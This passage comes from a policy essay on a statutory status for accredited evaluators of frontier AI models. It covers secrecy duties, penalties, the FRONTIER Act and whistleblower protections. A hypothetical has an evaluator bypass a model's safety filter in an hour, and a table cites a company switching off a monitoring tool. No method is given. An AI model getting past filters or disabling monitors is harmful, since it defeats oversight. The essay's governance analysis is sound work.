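| Assessors under OpenAI's 2025 terms | Nondisclosure agreement, for two years or as long as a trade secret lasts | Civil claim; loss of access | The assessor, with OpenAI's written approval |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | Agreement with OpenAI | Civil claim; loss of access | The investigators could describe scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
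| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | Civil claim; loss of access | METR, without approval, subject to narrow redactions it can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | Civil claim; loss of access | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreement with OpenAI | Civil claim; loss of access | Apollo, subject to redactions; employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
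| AISI staff and contractors | Official Secrets Act 1989; terms of employment or contract | Up to two years in prison, but only for protected categories; dismissal | The institute, within its agreements with companies |
| CAISI employees and deemed employees | Trade Secrets Act | Up to a year in prison, a fine, loss of the job | CAISI, within its agreements with companies |
| Experts whom the European Commission appoints | Article 78 of the EU AI Act | None in the Act; national law or contract may provide one | Probably the Commission, without trade secrets |
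| California's registered auditors and verification organisations | Independence and record-keeping rules; secrecy probably by contract | Probably a civil claim only | Probably whatever the contract allows |
| Illinois's compliance auditors, from 2028 | State audit law; secrecy probably by contract | Probably a civil claim only | Depends on the audit law and the contract |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Contract with the company | Civil claim; loss of access | Whatever the contract allows |

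## What would a law on accredited AI evaluators have to say?

A law on accredited evaluators would have to settle who grants the status, what an evaluator must keep secret, how the state punishes a leak, and when she may speak out anyway. An accredited evaluator would be an outsider whom the state approves to test frontier AI models under a statutory duty of confidentiality. As of early December 2026, no published proposal appears to cover all of these points, and none appears to put evaluators under an oath like the Census Bureau's. The proposals concentrate on giving evaluators access to companies and protecting them from legal action by the companies.

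### What the existing proposals contain

Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked AI companies to commit not to sue people who test their models in good faith and in the public interest, and not to close their accounts, provided they follow the established practice for disclosing security flaws. The proposal adds no new penalty for researchers. Its most important condition is that a company shouldn't have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's terms gave them that discretion at the time.

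Other researchers have worked on structured access, or letting outsiders use a model in controlled ways without handing it over. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Bucknall and Trager's 2023 paper, among others, to argue that the interfaces companies offer don't give evaluators enough depth or flexibility. It treats the companies' worries about theft and misuse as an unsolved problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. A legislator could use those categories, but they don't cover the legal position of the person who gets access.

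In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) come closer to a legal status by discussing tiered accreditation for auditing organisations and a safe harbour from liability for auditors. The safe harbour would reduce the auditor's legal risk, whereas sworn status increases it. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce that audit AI companies, so they have an interest in the liability rule as well as expertise.

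The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. A new official in the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one to assess its safety practices continuously. The developer could impose confidentiality requirements on the verifier, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's duty of secrecy would therefore still come mainly from the developer's terms.

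The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the whole bill. It lists civil penalties for developers and criminal penalties for wilfully breaking an emergency order, but no offence for an evaluator who leaks confidential information. A verifier could still lose its licence, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke it if the verifier failed to meet its obligations.

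California may go further. In November the governor published recommendations on which a panel of experts had advised the state. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and could revoke their licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

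Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would rely on the government instead. His American AI Security Act would require developers to show powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review them, or 60 with an extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Secrecy laws already bind government reviewers, so this bill has less need to create a new legal status for them.

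The FRONTIER Act may not survive in its present form. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what kind of AI law will follow. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

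### Who accredits, and whom

Evaluators should be accredited by a body other than the developer, which now decides who gets access. There is a precedent in Britain's 2017 Act, under which the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers to use data that other departments hold. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets researchers who want a private company's data.

In a federal country, the law must also specify which government accredits evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for third-party auditing, which could displace much of what California has proposed. California's auditors would then need a federal licence to assess the largest developers.

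The law should probably accredit both the organisation and the person. The state can check an organisation's finances, security and conflicts of interest once, as Australia does. But it is unclear whether the penalties in Australia's law apply to a visiting scholar. Eurostat avoids this uncertainty by also having each researcher sign a declaration. An AI evaluator who signed one would know what she had promised, and a prosecutor could prove that she knew.

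Training could be a condition of personal accreditation. Accredited researchers in Britain have to pass a course. The US aviation regulator's certification scheme also requires third-party auditors to complete training in an aerospace quality standard called AS9100, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits. The review found that over half of the documents it covered didn't specify who the auditor was supposed to be.

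### A duty to let evaluators in

Most statutory gateways leave the data holder free to refuse, and in Australia nearly all of them did. An accreditation law that let developers refuse would probably leave accredited evaluators with nothing to evaluate. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to give its verifier access on request to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a model.

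If the law sets only a general duty to give access, a developer could give an evaluator a chat window for three days and claim to have complied. The law, or regulations under it, should therefore set minimum terms for the kind of access, the information and the time an evaluator gets. The House bill's requirement that verifiers describe any material limits in their reports would also help, because the regulator could see what the developer had withheld.

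The bill's fine for a violation is at most $1 million a day. A developer that just met the revenue threshold would have earned about $4.6 million a day over three years, so the fine could take more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would take about 2%, which might cost the company less than an embarrassing finding would. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would remain a deterrent as companies grow.

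### What an evaluator must keep secret

Census law protects every answer a respondent gives, which is reasonable because the public loses little by not knowing one cement maker's sales. But an AI developer's files contain things the public has good reason to know. A blanket duty of confidentiality would cover the fact that a model is dangerous as well as the instructions for misusing it.

A graded duty would fit better. Canada's Statistics Act is a precedent, because it punishes leaks that could move a price more heavily than others. The grades for AI might look like this:

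| Information | Example | Whom an evaluator may tell without the developer's consent | Sanction for a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could cause serious harm, or nobody could recall it | Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; a working method for getting the model to attack a power grid | Designated staff at the regulator | Criminal |
| Trade secrets | How much computing power a training run used | The regulator, or her own lawyer | Civil penalty; criminal if she sells it |
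| Safety findings | The model can attack a power grid; the company switched off a monitoring tool | The regulator at once, and anyone after a short notice period | None |

The boundary between safety findings and trade secrets would cause disputes. For example, a finding that a model became dangerous after a particular kind of training concerns safety, but it may also reveal a trade secret. Someone other than the developer has to decide such cases quickly, and the regulator is the obvious candidate.

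### Fault, penalty and duration

Requiring knowledge or recklessness for the criminal offence, as section 66 of Britain's Digital Economy Act does, seems about right. An evaluator who posted her code online and forgot that a file contained a dangerous prompt would probably not be convicted. Australia's 2022 Act has a civil penalty for that kind of carelessness, and the regulator could also suspend her.

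A maximum sentence of two years, as in Britain, would be long enough for most extradition treaties to apply. Longer sentences probably add little deterrence. Existing economic espionage laws already carry much heavier sentences for selling a model's weights to a foreign government.

The duty shouldn't last for life in every case. A household's census answers can embarrass someone decades later, but the computing power behind a model matters little once nobody has used the model for years. The law could adopt the time limits in OpenAI's 2025 terms, which protect trade secrets for longer. Information that could cause serious harm should stay secret until the regulator releases it, even if the evaluator has changed jobs. Here the law could copy the wording in US census law that covers former staff.

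### What an evaluator may publish, and whom she must tell

Britain requires accredited researchers to publish their results, and EU vetted researchers must commit to publishing theirs. A law on AI evaluators could give them a right to publish safety findings, subject to redactions. The FRONTIER Act has a workable rule for reports that developers publish about themselves. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for at least five years, and send the regulator an unredacted copy. The same rule for evaluators' reports would let the regulator see whether a redaction protected a secret or concealed a failure. The law could also let evaluators dispute redactions in public, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to do.

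The evaluator should also report directly to the regulator. Under the House bill, the verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

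That trigger is high. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that could shut down a single hospital's computers might fall below this, and the verifier could then leave the finding for its next regular report. The verifier may report more often, but a law would do better to set a lower threshold for telling the regulator than for stopping a release.

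An evaluator also needs protection if she reports something outside her assignment. The existing US immunity from trade secret claims is too narrow, and the exceptions in section 66 of the British Act are a better model. California's experts recommended extending the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. This would help embedded evaluators, although it isn't clear that a METR employee would count as the developer's contractor. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but the regulator would have to review only the reports from developers.

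People inside the company need protection too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

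OpenAI denied that safety concerns had played any part in the firings. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three disclosed. They may have shared far more than METR needed or just done their jobs.

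A statute could reduce this uncertainty by making accredited evaluators lawful recipients of information relevant to an assessment. An employee who gave them such information would not breach any duty to her employer, just as section 64 of the British Act overrides duties of confidence. The employer could still dismiss an employee who gave it to a journalist.

### Losing the status, and evaluators from abroad

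A regulator must be able to suspend an evaluator the same day it suspects a leak. The evaluator also needs a real appeal, because a regulator or a developer might use a suspension to stop a critical report. Britain's accreditation appeals are a poor model because they consider only procedure. New Zealand's review by someone who had no part in the decision and Australia's appeal to a tribunal are better models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce has to justify an emergency order. A suspended evaluator could have the same right.

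Licensing laws sometimes leave the procedures for suspending or terminating a registration to be written later. An earlier version of SB 813, California's law on verification organisations, would have required a commission to develop them for auditors, according to a State Assembly analysis.

A nationality rule like the Bureau of Economic Analysis's would exclude too many AI evaluators, because few people are qualified and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the main testers of American models. The law could instead require evaluators to be in the country while they use the most dangerous material, as the UK has proposed for its accredited researchers. For other material, it could use New Zealand's test of whether the person is under a comparable duty of confidentiality at home. German law is a precedent for extending the confidentiality offence to evaluators who leave the country.

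### A dangerous finding, and a developer that wants silence

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 21 days. An evaluator at a non-profit finds that the model can take over the control systems of town water plants without human help. The developer adds a filter, tells her the problem is solved and reminds her that the finding is confidential. She gets past the filter in an hour. She wants to tell the government and, if it doesn't act, the public.

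Under a contract like OpenAI's 2025 terms, she needs written approval to publish. If she publishes anyway, the developer can ask a court to stop her, sue her organisation, and immediately end its access. A confidential report to an official is safer, but the trade secret immunity helps her only if she suspects that the developer is breaking a law. She might suspect this because California requires large developers to implement their own safety frameworks, and this developer's framework may rule out such a release. A court might also refuse to enforce a contract that stopped her from reporting a danger to the government, but she would find that out only after the developer had sued. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, she could publish the finding and dispute any redaction. So the outcome depends largely on the terms her organisation negotiated months earlier.

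Now suppose she has sworn an oath modelled on Title 13, the US census law. Sworn staff may share records only with other sworn staff. If the regulator's officials have taken the same oath, she can tell them, and the developer can't object. This is an improvement on the contract. But if the regulator does nothing, warning the water companies, a member of Congress or a newspaper could bring her up to five years in prison, because section 214 has no exception for the public interest. Even written permission from the regulator wouldn't protect her. If the release led to an attack, a town that sued the developer might not be able to get her notes, because census law also keeps confidential reports out of court.

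Under accreditation with a public-interest exception, she would have to send her report to the regulator and the developer within 72 hours, so both would have it by day 3. Suppose the law gives the regulator ten days to act or to explain why it won't. On day 13, eight days before the release, she may publicly disclose that the model can attack water plants and that the filter fails. She must still withhold the method, because attackers could use it whatever her motives.

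If the regulator acts, it could use emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the penalty for ignoring it could reach $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full 45 days.

| | Contract requiring approval | Oath modelled on Title 13 | Accreditation with a public-interest exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the regulator | Possibly a breach, unless the terms allow it or the developer is breaking a law | Lawful if the officials are sworn under the same law | Required within 72 hours |
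| Publishing a warning without the method | Breach of contract | Crime, up to five years in prison | Lawful from day 13 |
| Publishing the method | Breach of contract, and perhaps a trade secret claim | Crime, up to five years | Crime, up to two years |
| Keeping her access afterwards | The developer decides | The agency that swore her in decides | The regulator decides, and she can appeal |

The exception is risky for developers because evaluators make mistakes, and a false alarm eight days before a release could be very expensive. The ten days give the developer time to show the regulator that the filter works. An evaluator who publishes sooner should have to show that she reasonably believed the danger couldn't wait. A court would judge this, following the principle of Longpre and colleagues that a company shouldn't decide whether its critic acted in good faith.

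### Arguments for a statutory status

Making leaks a crime probably won't persuade many developers to admit evaluators by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted evaluators under contracts, and Australia's heavy penalties did not persuade agencies to share. Supporters can argue that developers would trust evaluators more if a leak were a crime. Companies are reluctant to give access, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes, and an evaluator with few assets can't pay for the loss of a valuable secret. A criminal penalty might also make a duty to admit evaluators easier to defend politically.

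Accreditation would also create a common standard. An evaluator now has to negotiate separately with each developer, and readers can't easily tell a thorough assessment from one done as a favour. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Sceptics reply that nobody yet knows how to write the standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains notoriously difficult. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment serves only to satisfy a law.

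The FRONTIER Act tries to address this problem by leaving testing methods out of the statute. Verifiers propose their own methods, and the Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, prefers this kind of competition among verifiers to detailed rules. The revocation rule gives verifiers a reason to record problems, but it might also make them attach so many warnings to every report that readers stop noticing them.

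The best argument for such a law is that it would make evaluators independent of developers' contracts. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. At a state senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR described a "soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies, according to CalMatters. If a statute set the duty of secrecy and guaranteed access, a company could no longer punish a critical report by ending the relationship.

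The company could still decide not to hire the evaluator again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. Either measure would do more for independence than any wording of a secrecy clause. The FRONTIER Act's rules on hiring verifiers include neither. They let the developer choose its verifier, but require verifiers to show independence from the industry and disclose their funding.

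### Arguments against

Critics can object that the threat of prison would chill criticism, because an evaluator who isn't sure whether a sentence in her report reveals a protected method will probably delete it. Punishing evaluators for disclosing a developer's commercial secrets would also be harder to justify under the US First Amendment than making intelligence officers keep the government's own secrets. Contracts chill criticism too, and they give the developer more control over what evaluators publish. The best response is to keep the criminal grade narrow and let an evaluator ask the regulator in advance whether a passage can be published. If the regulator doesn't answer within a few days, the law should treat the passage as cleared.

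The industry might capture the accreditor. A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for developers or hope to. An accreditor with a political motive could also refuse to accredit critics. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing an outside appeal would expose some of this. So would the annual report on verifiers' independence that the House bill requires from Congress's audit office. These safeguards work slowly, and a weak accreditor could do damage for years. OpenAI supports the bill's third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It might want credible scrutiny, or it might prefer one federal regulator to many state ones.

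Accreditation could also exclude independent researchers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, reports that model access, legal protection and institutional standing already determine who can carry out assessments that matter, and that people from the Global South are under-represented. A licence requirement could make this worse, as could California's registration rule for compliance auditors. A doctoral student in Nairobi who finds a flaw in a public chatbot shouldn't need a licence to report it.

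Legislators could largely answer this objection by limiting the new status to non-public access. Anyone could still test a released model, and the safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits and account bans. Only people who wanted to see unreleased models or internal records would need accreditation. Grants would help small organisations pay for the secure office and background checks.

Finally, if an evaluator leaked a model's weights, prosecution would come too late. Someone could copy them to servers in several countries within hours, and no court could get them back, so evaluators shouldn't take copies of weights away. For its annual compliance audits, the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying, much as the Census Bureau does in its research centers. Such rules can slow an evaluation, and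 a developer could use them to obstruct one. But an evaluator can run most tests on the developer's own machines, and the penalty then only has to deter her from disclosing what she remembers.
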